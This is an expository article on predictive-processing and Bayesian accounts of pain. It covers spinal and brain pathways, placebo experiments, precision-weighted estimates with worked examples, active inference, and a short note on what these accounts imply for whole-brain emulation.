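# Pain as the brain's inference about bodily threat: predictive-processing accounts, their evidence, and brain emulation

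## Nociception, pain and the idea that perception is inference

Pain is the unpleasant experience that people usually have when something injures the body or threatens to. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of such damage or threat. Everyday speech has one word for both because they nearly always occur together, but one can occur without the other, and much pain research concerns how far the two can diverge. One explanation comes from predictive-processing accounts, which hold that pain is the brain's estimate of threat to the body, made by combining signals from the body with what the brain already expects. The main rival view treats pain as a form of transduction, the direct conversion of a physical state into a neural signal. On that view, the nervous system can strengthen or weaken the signal but makes no inferences.

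The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the field's main professional body, adopted the current standard definition of pain in 2020. It calls pain an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with injury to tissue or the threat of injury, or that resembles an experience of that kind. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes the two years of debate over the wording. The 1979 definition had included pain "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to exclude newborns and animals because they cannot speak. The 14-member task force also tried "typically caused by" tissue injury, then returned to the older, looser "associated with", which does not assert cause and effect. Of the 808 members of the public who responded to the task force's draft, 41.7 per cent were satisfied with it and 41.5 per cent were not. A note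 to the final version adds that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons.

The IASP defines nociception as the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli. A noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue or threatens to, such as strong heat. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives an example of nociception without pain, in which a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rise, but the patient feels nothing.

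UCSF's example of the reverse, a patient who has pain after a stroke without any nociception, is more contentious. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, argue that nociception is necessary for pain though not sufficient, and that no one has convincingly demonstrated an exception. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because they also want to widen "nociception" to cover the activation of a whole nociceptive apparatus, including immune elements, which makes exceptions harder to find. Their claim is easier to test with a narrower definition, in which a nociceptive signal is activity in nociceptors (the sensory neurons that respond to noxious stimuli) or in the spinal and brainstem pathways that carry their signals upward. Whether pain can occur without that activity is an empirical question, however one defines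 nociception.

### The pathway up and the pathway down

Suppose someone steps barefoot on a very hot stone. Nociceptors in the skin turn the heat into electrical impulses. Their cell bodies sit in small clusters beside the spinal cord, and their fibres run into the dorsal horn, the rear part of the cord's grey matter. Thinly insulated A-delta fibres conduct at 20 to 30 metres per second and uninsulated C fibres at 0.5 to 2, according to *The Role of the Thalamus in Nociception*. Over a metre of leg, the fast signal takes about a twentieth of a second and the slow one takes half a second to two seconds. People notice the gap as a sharp pain followed by a duller, burning one.

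The dorsal horn processes the message before it reaches the brain. Some of its output goes to motor neurons in the cord and triggers a reflex that pulls the foot away, which does not require the brain. The rest passes through a dense network of small local excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the balance between them affects what is sent to the brain. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) explains that when inflammation or nerve injury upsets this balance, a noxious stimulus can hurt more (hyperalgesia) and a light touch can begin to hurt (allodynia).

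The signal travels up from the dorsal horn by several routes at once. The best known, the spinothalamic tract, crosses to the other side of the cord and runs up to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain that filters sensory signals and passes them to the cortex. Other tracts end in the brainstem, including one that reaches the parabrachial complex, which works as a general alarm and connects directly to the amygdala, a structure central to fear and other emotions. Older textbooks assigned the location and type of pain to the somatosensory areas of the cortex, its unpleasantness to the cingulate cortex, and its intensity to the posterior insula. Van Strien and Hollmann consider this too simple. Pain often persists after large lesions in these systems, and no region of the brain deals with pain exclusively. The division still has some support, though. Some patients with damage to the insula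 develop pain asymbolia, in which they recognise a stimulus as painful but have no negative emotional reaction to it, so the "sensory" half of the IASP definition can occur without the "emotional" half.

The brain also controls nociceptive signals through pathways that run down to the spinal cord, a process called descending modulation. Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo Analgesia*, trace the main route from the front part of the cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, through the amygdala and hypothalamus, to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. The periaqueductal gray projects heavily to the rostral ventromedial medulla, low in the brainstem, which in turn acts on the dorsal horn. The medulla has "ON" cells that strengthen nociceptive signals and "OFF" cells that weaken them. Opioid drugs produce much of their effect through this route. Other descending pathways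 include a noradrenaline pathway from the locus coeruleus, another brainstem nucleus, and a direct pathway from the cingulate cortex to the dorsal horn that bypasses the brainstem.

Calling these pathways "up" and "down" is somewhat misleading. The periaqueductal gray, which is central to descending control, itself responds strongly to noxious stimuli, and the medulla sends connections back up to it and from there to the cingulate. Büchel and colleagues therefore propose that the two pathways form a single loop in which every stage both receives signals and corrects them. Predictive processing needs such a loop, but the wiring is weak evidence for the theory because many feedback systems have the same structure without modelling anything.

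The idea that the brain alters nociceptive signals on their way up is fairly recent. In the older view, pain mirrors injury. Descartes compared the nerve from a burnt foot to a rope with a bell at the far end. In *Pain Mechanisms*, Melzack and Wall (1965) argued against a later scientific version of this view, in which dedicated receptors in the skin send signals along a fixed line to a pain centre in the brain. Their counterexamples included American soldiers wounded at the Anzio beachhead in the Second World War, most of whom told the anaesthetist Henry Beecher that they had no pain, or too little to want medication. Gate control theory replaced the fixed line with a gate in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. Activity in large fibres, which carry touch, tends to close the gate, activity in small fibres tends to open it, and descending signals from the brain can also act on it. In *Pain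 modulation in the spinal cord*, Woolf (2022), who began his career working with Wall, judges the proposed circuit obsolete. Some C fibres respond to gentle touch, some fast fibres are nociceptors, and healthy C fibres show almost none of the resting activity that was supposed to hold the gate open. The theory's lasting claim is that the spinal cord modifies the signal before it reaches the brain. This claim does not favour either side in the dispute about inference, because a mechanism can change a signal without estimating anything, as a volume knob does.

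### Perception as inference

The predictive accounts also have roots in the study of vision. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception rests on unconscious inference. The sense organs register only effects, such as a pattern of activity on the retina, and the perceiver has to infer their probable causes, without noticing the inference or being able to stop it. In one of his examples, if you close your eyes and press gently at the outer corner of one of them, a patch of light appears towards the nose. No light has entered the eye, but the finger excites the outer side of the retina. Throughout life, activity there has nearly always meant a light on the nose side, so you see one there. Knowing about the finger does not make the patch go away. Similarly, "expectation" in this literature often refers to something that a person's conscious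 beliefs cannot change.

Predictive processing is the modern family of theories that grew from this idea. These theories hold that the brain perceives and acts by reducing the mismatch between the signals it predicts and those it receives. Their vocabulary comes from statistics, and one example can illustrate most of it. A woman drops a glass in her kitchen one night. The next morning she crosses the floor barefoot in the dark and feels a jab under her heel, which could be a splinter of glass or a crust of bread.

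Her brain's generative model is its internal model of how causes in the body and the world produce sensory signals: roughly what a splinter would do to the nociceptors in the heel, and what a crust would do. The model runs from causes to signals, and perception has to run it backwards. Büchel and colleagues suppose that inheritance sets its initial form and that experience refines it over a lifetime. The prior is what the system expects before the current signal arrives, held as a range of values with probabilities. After last night, the prior gives glass a fair chance. The likelihood is how probable the current signal is under each possible state of the body. It is easy to misread as the chance that there is glass in the heel, when it is really the chance of *this jab* if there were glass there, set beside the chance of this jab if there were only a crust. The posterior is the estimate that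 results when prior and likelihood are combined. On a predictive account, how much the heel hurts depends on the posterior, so the same crust could hurt more this morning than it would have yesterday. (Usage varies a little. Lersch, Frickmann and colleagues (2023), in *Analgesia for the Bayesian Brain*, call the whole internal model the prior.)

How much the accident with the glass affects the estimate depends on precision, the inverse of variance. A precise prior concentrates its probability on a narrow range of values, a precise signal leaves little doubt about its source, and the more precise of the two gets more weight. If the woman's feet are numb with cold, the signal from her heel is imprecise, so last night's accident counts for more. Prediction error is the difference between the predicted signal and the signal received, and it drives revisions to the estimate.

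Büchel and colleagues apply this scheme to the pain pathways. Each level of the nervous system sends predictions to the level below, where they serve as priors, and each level sends up only the unpredicted part of the signal. The descending pathway would then carry predictions and the ascending one prediction errors. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge that the neural details remain speculative, and they limit the proposal to short-lived pain in healthy people. In the brain, precision would probably take the form of gain, meaning how strongly the neurons that signal errors respond. Transduction theorists also say the brain adjusts gain, so both sides expect recordings to show the brain turning down nociceptive signals. Distinguishing the two accounts therefore requires a more specific prediction, a difficulty that recurs throughout the debate.

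### Placebo, nocebo and three open questions

Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments that change what people expect but keep the stimulus the same. A placebo effect is an improvement caused by the expectation of benefit rather than by the treatment's own action. A nocebo effect is the harmful counterpart. *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) dates the word to 1961. For pain, the terms are placebo hypoalgesia, a decrease in pain caused by expecting relief, and nocebo hyperalgesia, an increase in pain caused by expecting more pain. ("Placebo analgesia" is also common, but analgesia strictly means the absence of pain, which placebos seldom achieve.) These expectations can come from what a doctor says, from past treatment, or from watching someone else suffer.

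These effects can be very large, at least in what people report. Colloca describes a case in New Zealand, where the maker of a thyroid medicine moved production to another country in 2007. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the tablet's colour, size and taste changed. Reports of side effects went from 14 in thirty years to more than 1,400 in eighteen months. The inactive ingredients also changed, so expectation may not explain every case, and a count of reports doesn't measure how much anyone's symptoms changed. Pain ratings in a laboratory are also reports, so they leave the same doubt about how much the pain itself changed.

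Placebo and nocebo effects fit the idea that pain combines expectation with nociceptive signal, but they also fit less specific theories. Three narrower questions are in dispute. The first is whether a precise expectation changes pain more than a vague one, as the model predicts. The second is whether expectation acts on the signal in the spinal cord, on later processing in the brain, or only on the pain rating a person gives. The third is whether pain can arise with no nociceptive signal at all.

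The answers matter for whole-brain emulation as well as for medicine. A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings in enough detail to behave as that brain does. Nobody has built one of a human brain. If somebody does, whether switching off its nociceptive inputs would spare it pain depends on which account is right. That should be enough if pain requires a nociceptive signal, but if pain is an estimate of threat, a strong enough expectation of injury might still produce it, and switching off the inputs would not remove that expectation. It also matters where expectation acts, because an emulation of the brain alone has no spinal cord, so any effect of expectation that works through the dorsal horn would be absent.

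## Pain as a weighted estimate of threat

The claim that expectation affects pain is too loose to test. The Bayesian version is stricter, because it includes a rule for how far an expectation should move the pain and for when the same expectation should move it less. Büchel and colleagues write the rule as Bayes' theorem applied to pain:

p(pain | sensory input) ∝ p(pain) × p(sensory input | pain)

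The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the likelihood. The brain multiplies the two for every possible level of pain, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. A level of pain gets a high probability only if the brain gave it some chance beforehand and it fits the signal.

### A worked example

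Modellers usually assume that the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. The posterior is then a bell curve too, and its mean is an average of the other two means, weighted by precision:

estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + input precision × input mean) ÷ (prior precision + input precision)

Precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation (SD), so halving the spread of a signal quadruples its weight.

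Suppose a nurse is about to change the dressing on a man's burnt hand, and the last change hurt badly. On a scale from 0 (no pain) to 100 (the worst imaginable), he expects 80, with an SD of 20. The signal from the hand alone would indicate 40, with an SD of 10. These numbers are illustrative. The signal's SD is half the expectation's, so the signal gets four times the weight, and the estimate is (80 + 4 × 40) ÷ 5, or 48.

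| Case | Prior: mean (SD) | Input: mean (SD) | Weight on prior | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 (20) | 40 (10) | 0.2 | 48 |
| Sharper prior | 80 (10) | 40 (10) | 0.5 | 60 |
| Vaguer input | 80 (20) | 40 (40) | 0.8 | 72 |

A man might have the sharper prior because his last five dressing changes all hurt about the same. He expects no more pain than before, and his hand is in the same state, but he is more certain, so on the Bayesian account he feels 60 instead of 48. A theory that people simply feel something close to what they expect doesn't explain that difference. Greater certainty always shifts pain towards the expected level. If he expected 20 instead of 80, it would lower his pain from 36 to 30.

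In the last row, only the signal is less precise, and the same expectation now dominates the estimate. Most research has focused on the prior. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects as Bayesian-Brain Phenomena* argues that this neglects the likelihood, and that paying attention to a sensation can change the likelihood's precision and its distance from the prior.

The combined estimate in the first row has an SD of about 9, slightly smaller than the signal's 10. If the man's expectations are usually about right, using them makes him more accurate on average than relying on the signal from his hand alone, though it causes errors when they are wrong. The Bayesian account uses this to explain why a sugar pill can relieve pain. On this view, placebo effects have no purpose of their own. They are illusions that occur when an experimenter gives false information to a system that usually does well by trusting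 its information.

Büchel and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Pollo and colleagues as support for the role of certainty. The experimenters told some patients that an infusion contained a powerful painkiller, and told others that it contained either a powerful painkiller or a placebo. The definite message produced the larger placebo effect. But the less certain message also implies less relief on average, which alone could explain the result. For example, if the drug would reduce pain from 60 to 40, someone who thinks there is an even chance of getting it expects 50 on average. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a note to their diagram of the experiment, saying they could have added a second prior centred on no relief.

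A later study that Büchel and colleagues cite comes closer to isolating the effect of precision. Colloca and colleagues (2010) secretly turned down a painful stimulus to convince people that a treatment worked, and four such trials produced a stronger and longer-lasting placebo effect than one. The stimulus was turned down by the same amount for everyone, so Büchel and colleagues attribute the difference to precision. But the extra trials would also lead a Bayesian learner to expect more relief on average, as well as making it more certain.

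### Applying the formula to an experiment

Büchel and colleagues' most detailed example is an earlier experiment of the same kind, reported in *How prior experience shapes placebo analgesia* (Colloca and Benedetti, 2006). Volunteers received brief electric shocks to the back of one hand and rated the pain of each from 0 to 10. A red light meant that a painful shock was coming. The experimenters said a green light meant that an electrode on the middle finger would switch on and numb the hand, but the electrode was a sham. During two training blocks, they secretly lowered the current after every green light so that people could feel the shock but it did not hurt. In the test block, every shock was at full strength, twice the person's pain threshold. People still rated the shocks after a green light as much less painful.

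Büchel and colleagues put the ratings in training at about 1 for green and 6 for red. They take 1 as the prior, 6 as the incoming signal, and the rating after a green light in the test as the posterior. Their article gives 3.5 both as the difference between red and green ratings in the test and as the level of pain that people felt. If 3.5 is the difference and red ratings stayed at 6, the green rating is 2.5 and the expectation has a weight of 0.7, more than twice that of the signal from the hand. If 3.5 is the level of pain, the expectation and the signal each have a weight of 0.5.

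The text of the original article doesn't show which is right, because Colloca and Benedetti give the mean ratings only in graphs. But they report that ratings after the red light changed significantly between the first training block and the test, which is why they measured the placebo effect as a difference within each block. So the assumption that these ratings stayed at 6 is doubtful. If they had risen to 7, both uses of 3.5 would be correct and the weight would be about 0.58.

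Calculating a weight this way doesn't test the model, because any green rating between 1 and 6 would fit the formula with some weight between 0 and 1. The prior is also a guess, since Colloca and Benedetti did not ask people what they expected.

The follow-up results are ambiguous in the same way. When the volunteers came back four to seven days later, the difference in pain between the lights had shrunk to about 2. Büchel and colleagues say that the expectation had become either less precise or less extreme. The formula can reproduce the change if the weight falls from 0.7 to 0.4, or if it stays at 0.7 and the expected pain rises from 1 to about 3. Colloca and Benedetti mention another possibility, that people had learned during the test block that the green light no longer worked. But the effect did not fade within that block, even though six full-strength shocks followed the green light,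 which is slightly hard to reconcile with a theory in which every prediction error revises the prior.

Another group of ten people went through the procedure in reverse. On the first day they were only told that the green light meant relief, and then received full-strength shocks after it. The verbal instruction alone produced no significant placebo effect. They returned days later for the same training as the others, but it produced no significant effect either. On a Bayesian reading, their prior still included the disappointment of the first day. The groups were small, but the result shows that the same training can have very different effects depending on what came before it.

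### What predictive coding adds

Nothing so far requires predictive coding, because a system could reach the formula's result in many ways, for instance by storing two numbers and averaging them. *A Bayesian Perspective on Sensory and Cognitive Integration in Pain Perception* (Anchisi and Zanon, 2015) models what the nervous system computes but does not specify which neurons do it.

Predictive coding is a proposal about the method. The brain begins with its prediction and corrects it by a fraction of the error:

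estimate = prior mean + gain × (input mean − prior mean)

The gain is the input's share of the total precision. For the man with the burnt hand that is 0.8, so the estimate is 80 + 0.8 × (40 − 80), which is 48 again. Chen (2023), in *Hierarchical predictive coding in distributed pain circuits*, sets out this equivalence, but starts with the signal and corrects it towards the prediction. The two methods give the same number, so they cannot be told apart by pain ratings. Evidence for predictive coding in particular has to come from measuring activity in the nervous system, some of which should follow the error rather than the stimulus.

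The other addition is a hierarchy in which predictions travel down and errors travel up. At a high level, the man's brain might represent the situation as a dressing change like the last one. From that it predicts strong pain in the hand, one level down, and from the pain it predicts heavy activity in the spinal neurons that serve the hand. If the spinal activity is lighter than predicted, the error travels up and lowers the estimate of pain in the hand. If enough error remains, it may also change the high-level representation, and the man concludes that the burn is healing.

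This arrangement explains where the priors come from, which plain Bayesian averaging leaves open. The posterior at each level serves as the prior for the level below. Empirical Bayes, a similar technique in statistics, estimates priors from the data. Büchel and colleagues add that the higher levels predict the coming signal's reliability as well as its strength, so context can change the weights along with the expected value. They speculate that opioids in the brainstem carry this information about precision.

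On these accounts, what a person feels depends on the estimate, and the error only corrects it. A fully expected pain should therefore still hurt, even though it produces no error. For example, someone who correctly predicts a pain of 80 has an error of zero but an estimate of 80.

Büchel and colleagues also cite computer simulations of vision in which removing the predictions from higher areas leaves the errors in lower areas uncorrected. They compare this failure at the top of the hierarchy to the loss of placebo effects in people with Alzheimer's disease and in volunteers whose prefrontal cortex researchers had disrupted with magnetic pulses. The comparison is loose, and if the prefrontal cortex is where people form or hold expectations of treatment, we would expect the same loss under nearly every theory of placebo.

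### Combining cues, rejecting them and updating over time

Tabor, Thacker and colleagues (2017, *Pain*) aim to explain all pain, brief or lasting, with a theory built from three parts drawn from research on the other senses.

Cue combination uses the same weighted average, with a second signal in place of the prior. People who try to locate a speaker use both sight and sound, and rely more on whichever is more precise. (The equation in the article swaps the two weights, so that the noisier cue counts for more, but the text and the diagram beside it are correct.) Tabor and colleagues apply the idea to a 2007 experiment by Moseley and Arntz, who paired a painfully cold stimulus with a red or a blue light. The same stimulus felt hotter and more painful with the red light, and for some people the colour doubled the pain. On the statistical account, red is evidence of heat and danger, which the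 brain combines with the evidence from the skin. Anchisi and Zanon show that the posterior is the same whether the light is treated as a signal or as the source of an expectation.

Averaging alone gives absurd results when the expectation and the signal are far apart. With the weights of the first example, a man who expected 80 and received a signal of 5, a light touch, would feel 20, because the expectation always has a weight of one fifth, however badly it fits the signal. Tabor and colleagues therefore add causal inference, in which the brain also estimates how likely it is that two pieces of information have the same cause, and combines them only to that extent.

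In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) studied how people combine sight and hearing. They presented 19 people with a simultaneous flash and tone, each in one of five positions, and asked where each had been. When the two were close together, the tone seemed nearer to the flash than it was, much as a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. The effect was weaker when they were farther apart. A model that weighed the possibility of one shared cause against that of two separate causes fitted the answers far better than a model that always merged the signals.

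For pain, this means a cue should lose its influence when it differs too much from the nerve signals. Büchel and colleagues reach the same conclusion about placebos. If training makes a treatment seem almost perfect and a severe shock then follows, people may stop believing they were treated and decide that someone deceived them. The placebo effect would then collapse instead of shrinking in proportion. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a failed placebo can be explained as a rejected cue. To rule out that explanation, experimenters have to specify beforehand how large a gap is too large.

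The remaining part is integration over time, in which each posterior becomes the next prior. If the man with the burn receives the same clear signal of 40 three times, his estimate goes from 80 to 48, then 44, then 43. With the vague signal it goes to 72, 67 and 63. He would need sixteen vague signals to come down as far as one clear signal takes him. (This assumes that the hand stays the same and that the errors in the signals are independent.)

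Tabor and colleagues use this to explain how pain can outlast an injury. Their example is a broken wrist in a cast. The cast prevents the patient from seeing, touching or moving the wrist, so there is little good evidence that it is healing. If the accident was frightening, the memory of it may be more precise than the current signals from the wrist, and the estimate of threat stays high. They extend the argument to phantom limbs, where there is no limb left to test the estimate against. They acknowledge that the cast example is a thought experiment, and they know of few studies of how people combine information about pain over time.

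Ongaro and Kaptchuk (2019), in *Symptom perception, placebo effects, and the Bayesian brain*, apply the same reasoning to medical symptoms in general. They suppose that the brain normally assumes the body is healthy and treats some variation in heartbeat, digestion and minor aches as noise. When the variation is too large for that assumption to explain, the brain looks for another explanation, and people feel a symptom if the best one is that something is wrong. In a new injury, the signal is clear and the brain has no strong prior, so pain follows damage closely. In many chronic conditions, the signals are ambiguous and the brain strongly expects pain, so pain has little to do with the state of the tissue.

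On this view, the brain also has to infer that the body is recovering. Ongaro and Kaptchuk cite experiments in which patients got much less relief from a painkiller when they did not know they were receiving it. They also explain that placebos have limits because a strong signal of continuing damage will eventually outweigh any expectation of relief. Their account explains a lot, but it is entirely verbal. Without numbers for "precise" and "ambiguous", it is easy to say after seeing the result that the expectation must have been stronger than the signal from the body.

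### What the brain estimates, and whether the estimate is the pain

These authors differ about what the brain is estimating. In Büchel and colleagues' formula, the unknown quantity is pain itself. Taken literally, this is odd, because pain is supposed to result from the inference, so there is no pain to estimate beforehand. Their examples instead treat the unknown as the intensity of the stimulus, expressed in units of pain. For Anchisi and Zanon, the brain estimates the stimulus's effect on the tissue, such as the severity of a lesion. For Tabor and colleagues, it estimates the threat to the body, and for Ongaro and Kaptchuk, it estimates whether something is wrong.

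In a laboratory, estimated intensity and estimated threat usually go together, since a stronger shock is also more threatening. Eating chilli is different. Capsaicin strongly excites the nociceptors that respond to heat but burns no tissue, and people who eat chillies every day are in no danger and know it. Chilli should hurt them if pain follows estimated intensity, but very little if it follows estimated threat. It often does still burn them. A defender of the threat view can reply that the relevant prior is unconscious and evolved before anyone cooked with chillies. If so, a person's stated beliefs about danger are poor evidence of the prior, and experiments that rely on those beliefs are much less convincing.

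A further claim is that the estimate is what a person feels. Ongaro and Kaptchuk state it directly: "we feel pain because we predict that we are in pain". This does not follow from the mathematics. A burns surgeon who examines the man's hand also combines experience with evidence to estimate how bad the damage is, but feels no pain as a result. A defender of the claim could reply that pain requires an estimate that the brain makes unconsciously, about its own body, and uses to control behaviour. The explanation would then depend heavily on those extra conditions, which are not part of Bayes' rule.

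Anchisi and Zanon separate the estimate from the experience. A posterior covers a range of possibilities, but people feel one pain, so their model includes a decision step that selects a single intensity according to how harmful each possible error would be. If all errors are equally harmful, it selects the most probable value. Otherwise, the same estimate of damage can lead to different intensities of pain. For example, a soldier's brain could correctly judge a wound to be severe and still produce little pain, because pain at that moment would be dangerous. Tabor and colleagues also write that the brain works out which experience would best serve the organism's immediate aims, which would make pain closer to a choice about what to feel than to a measurement of damage.

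Critics of placebo research have argued since the 1960s that a placebo may leave the sensation unchanged and only make people tolerate more before they call it pain. Büchel and colleagues reply that sensing and deciding cannot be meaningfully separated in a hierarchical system, because there is no point where one ends and the other begins. If they are right, one of the main disputes about placebo, whether it changes the pain or only the rating, has no clear answer even in principle. But their argument assumes the hierarchy that the evidence is supposed to establish, so someone who doubts the hierarchy has no reason to give up the distinction between sensing and deciding.

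### Predictions

An expectation's mean and precision nearly always change together in ordinary life, as they did in the infusion experiment. Büchel and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary them separately. Their proposals and those in the other papers give the following predictions.

- With the stimulus fixed at a level that people normally rate 60, an expectation of 40 should relieve more pain than an expectation of 50, and a precise version of either should relieve more than a vague version with the same mean.
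- Expectation should have more effect when the signal from the body is variable. Placebos should therefore do more for the fluctuating pain of irritable bowel syndrome than for a brief, well-defined shock of the same average intensity.
- Cues should stop working when they are too far from the signal. Tabor and colleagues suggest teaching people that red goes with more heat and blue with less, then pairing red with 41°C and blue with 49°C. As the mismatch grows, colour should cease to affect pain.
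- If people have experienced only strong and weak shocks, their prior should have two peaks. A medium shock without any cue should then feel either strong or weak, and ratings should gather near those two levels instead of in the middle. Anchisi and Zanon derived this from their model before they tested it.
- Earlier pain should carry over to later pain. If someone receives pulses of 42°C on the left arm and 48°C on the right, and then 45°C on both, the right arm should hurt more.
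- A heat stimulus that creeps up too slowly to notice, drops suddenly and creeps back to where it began should leave people in less pain than before, although the temperature is the same. Tabor and colleagues base this on a visual illusion in which a sharp edge between two identical greys makes one look lighter.
- A brain region that responds only to pain should react to a painful stimulus about equally whether or not the person expected it, because as the prediction grows the surprise shrinks. Its response to heat that is not painful should rise with the expectation of pain, since there the prediction grows and nothing offsets it. Büchel and colleagues suggest looking in the posterior insula.
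- Activity in the periaqueductal gray just before a stimulus should predict how well a placebo will work, and a drug that blocks opioids should abolish the connection.

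## Pain as part of how a whole body protects itself

In the accounts so far, the brain estimates a threat and the person feels the result, but the accounts leave out what the person then does. Anchisi and Zanon included a decision step in their model, but for simplicity they treated all errors as equally serious and did not explore that step further. Other researchers start from behaviour. They propose that pain exists to make people pull away, guard the sore place, rest and learn what to avoid.

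### Active inference

A system can reduce prediction error by changing its estimate to fit the signal, or by acting to make the signal fit the prediction. Predictive-processing theorists call the second method active inference.

Suppose a cyclist falls on her elbow. Her brain's generative model predicts signals from an undamaged body, but the nociceptors in her elbow send very different ones. Her brain can reduce this prediction error by revising its estimate to treat the elbow as injured. She can also reduce the error by holding her arm against her ribs, which protects the elbow from being stretched or knocked. Its nociceptors then fire less, and their signals move back towards the prediction.

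The theory also covers how she folds the arm. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* describes a version in which the motor cortex sends the spinal cord predictions about the muscles and joints instead of commands. The brain predicts the signals that a folded arm would produce. Because the arm is still hanging down, the prediction is wrong, and reflex loops in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the arm matches it. Meanwhile, the brain has to give little weight to the evidence that the arm is hanging down. Otherwise it would correct the prediction, and the arm would not move.

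But the cyclist also predicts that straightening her elbow will hurt, and she does not act to make that come true. Tabor and Burr, in *Bayesian learning models of pain*, give the example of someone who expects bending to pick up a heavy box to hurt, and so hesitates or avoids it. Active inference therefore has to separate predictions that work as goals, such as an undamaged body, from those that are only forecasts. The usual method is to build preferences into the model as priors. These priors assign high probability to the preferred states, and the system selects the actions most likely to lead to them. Other theories use rewards and penalties. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of computational models, notes that algebra can convert one approach into the other, so people's behaviour may not show which one the brain uses. Tabor and Burr leave open whether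 active inference can do without reward and value.

### Prediction in the whole body

In 2022, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Thacker proposed an "embodied" theory that extends active inference beyond the brain. In their view, the nervous, endocrine (hormonal) and immune systems work together as a single system that reduces prediction error. This system predicts that the body will stay within the range of states it needs to survive.

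In the cyclist's elbow, blood vessels constrict, blood clots and the tissue becomes inflamed, which helps to keep out microbes. Her heart rate changes, and stress hormones release energy for what she has to do next. A slower hormonal phase later returns her body to normal. The embodied theory counts all of this as active inference. On this view, inflammation is an action just as folding the arm is, because it moves the body back towards the predicted state.

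Kiverstein and colleagues also apply the theory to single cells. They treat a nociceptor's continuous background activity as a prediction that the surrounding tissue is intact, and its firing as a prediction error. After an injury, nociceptors begin to respond to normally harmless stimuli, which Kiverstein and colleagues describe as the cell updating its prediction. However, Woolf noted in his review of gate control that healthy C fibres have almost no resting activity. Kiverstein and colleagues can answer that background activity includes electrical and chemical processes other than firing, but every living cell has those, so a liver cell would also be making predictions. They seem willing to accept this, since they describe cells in general as reducing prediction error.

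Kiverstein and colleagues use a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket, to explain how many small predictors can form one large one. In a network of variables that influence one another, a variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes the rest useless for predicting it. They treat Markov blankets as the boundaries of living systems. An immune cell has one, and so do the immune system and the whole person. Because the blankets are nested, they argue, pain can be a state of the whole person even though a person is made up of cells and organs.

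They want the theory to explain why pain is both a local sensation and what the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski called "an attitude towards the environment". The cyclist's pain is in her elbow, but it also changes how she experiences her surroundings. A bag of shopping looks too heavy, and a crowded train becomes a place where someone might knock her arm. They propose that predictions about the inside of the body and predictions about the world continually shape each other, so the world seems to offer fewer possibilities when the body is under threat.

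The presence of other people can change pain. Kiverstein and colleagues adopt a proposal that the brain treats support from others as evidence of safety, which lowers the precision of the error signals from the injury. Securely attached people report less pain when their partner is present, but people who tend to avoid closeness report more. The theory can accommodate both results by assuming that the two groups have learned to associate different things with company, but the results would be stronger evidence for the theory if it had predicted the difference.

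None of this explains why pain hurts, and Kiverstein and colleagues say their account does not fully explain it either. They suggest, following the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, that an organism feels a need when the need is pressing and the organism is unsure how to meet it. The strength of pain would then depend on how uncertain the organism is about its safety. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian formula, in which a man who is sure a dressing change will hurt badly feels more pain than one who is unsure. The two accounts agree only if "uncertain about safety" means "probably in danger", but the degree of uncertainty is different from the probability of danger.

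### Pain as a signal for learning and control

Guarding protects the elbow on the first day, but the cyclist also has to learn when to stop guarding it. In many theories of learning about pain, the learner stores a single number for how strongly a cue or movement goes with pain. Tabor and Burr object that this number leaves out how sure the learner is, and that the learner does not seek evidence. They describe learning in pain as continually predicting how one's actions will affect one's body. The cyclist can rest to stay within limits she knows are safe, or use the arm to find out whether those limits have changed.

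Tabor and Burr illustrate how this can fail with a patient who has a painful knee and predicts, with high precision, that using it will damage it. The patient's brain also gives high precision to small fluctuations in the signals from the knee, which then seem to confirm the danger. When an X-ray shows no structural cause, the patient concludes that the doctor has missed something. This seems irrational to the doctor but follows reasonably from what the patient already believes. Tabor and Burr acknowledge that Bayesian models have yet to outperform simpler temporal-difference models in laboratory tests of learning about pain.

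Seymour (2019), in *Pain: a precision signal for reinforcement learning and control*, proposes that pain is the punishment signal from which the brain learns. The proposal builds on temporal-difference models from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from reward and punishment. These models update an expected value at each step, without waiting for the final outcome. When a child touches a hot stove, pulling the hand away limits that burn, but most of the benefit of the pain comes from the child avoiding hot stoves later.

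If that is pain's function, the most useful pain is not always the most accurate. Brief pain should be stronger when the person can learn more from it and will be able to use what they learn. Lasting pain should weaken when the person has something to learn about relief, because relief is then what matters. Seymour cites a 2018 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which lasting pain fell when relief was uncertain but controllable.

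Several systems use the pain signal. Innate defences act within a few hundred milliseconds. Pavlovian learning triggers them at the first warning, instrumental learning reinforces actions that bring relief, and deliberate planning handles new or complicated situations. Seymour matches these systems with levels of sensory processing, with crude signals in the spinal cord and brainstem driving the fast defences and conscious pain informing planning. In 2020, Seymour and Mancini developed this into a hierarchical model in which inference, the search for information and the control of action run in parallel. In their model, the brain infers pain and also uses it to learn and to select actions.

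In *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, Seymour, Crook and Chen apply the same approach to recovery. They propose that the brain continuously infers the state of an injury from many sources, including nociceptors, the sight of blood, immune signals and hormones. The inferred state leads the animal to rest and guard the injury, but resting and guarding hide evidence that the injury has healed, as the cast did in Tabor and colleagues' example of the broken wrist. Seymour and colleagues call this information restriction and suggest that it can help turn ordinary pain into chronic pain.

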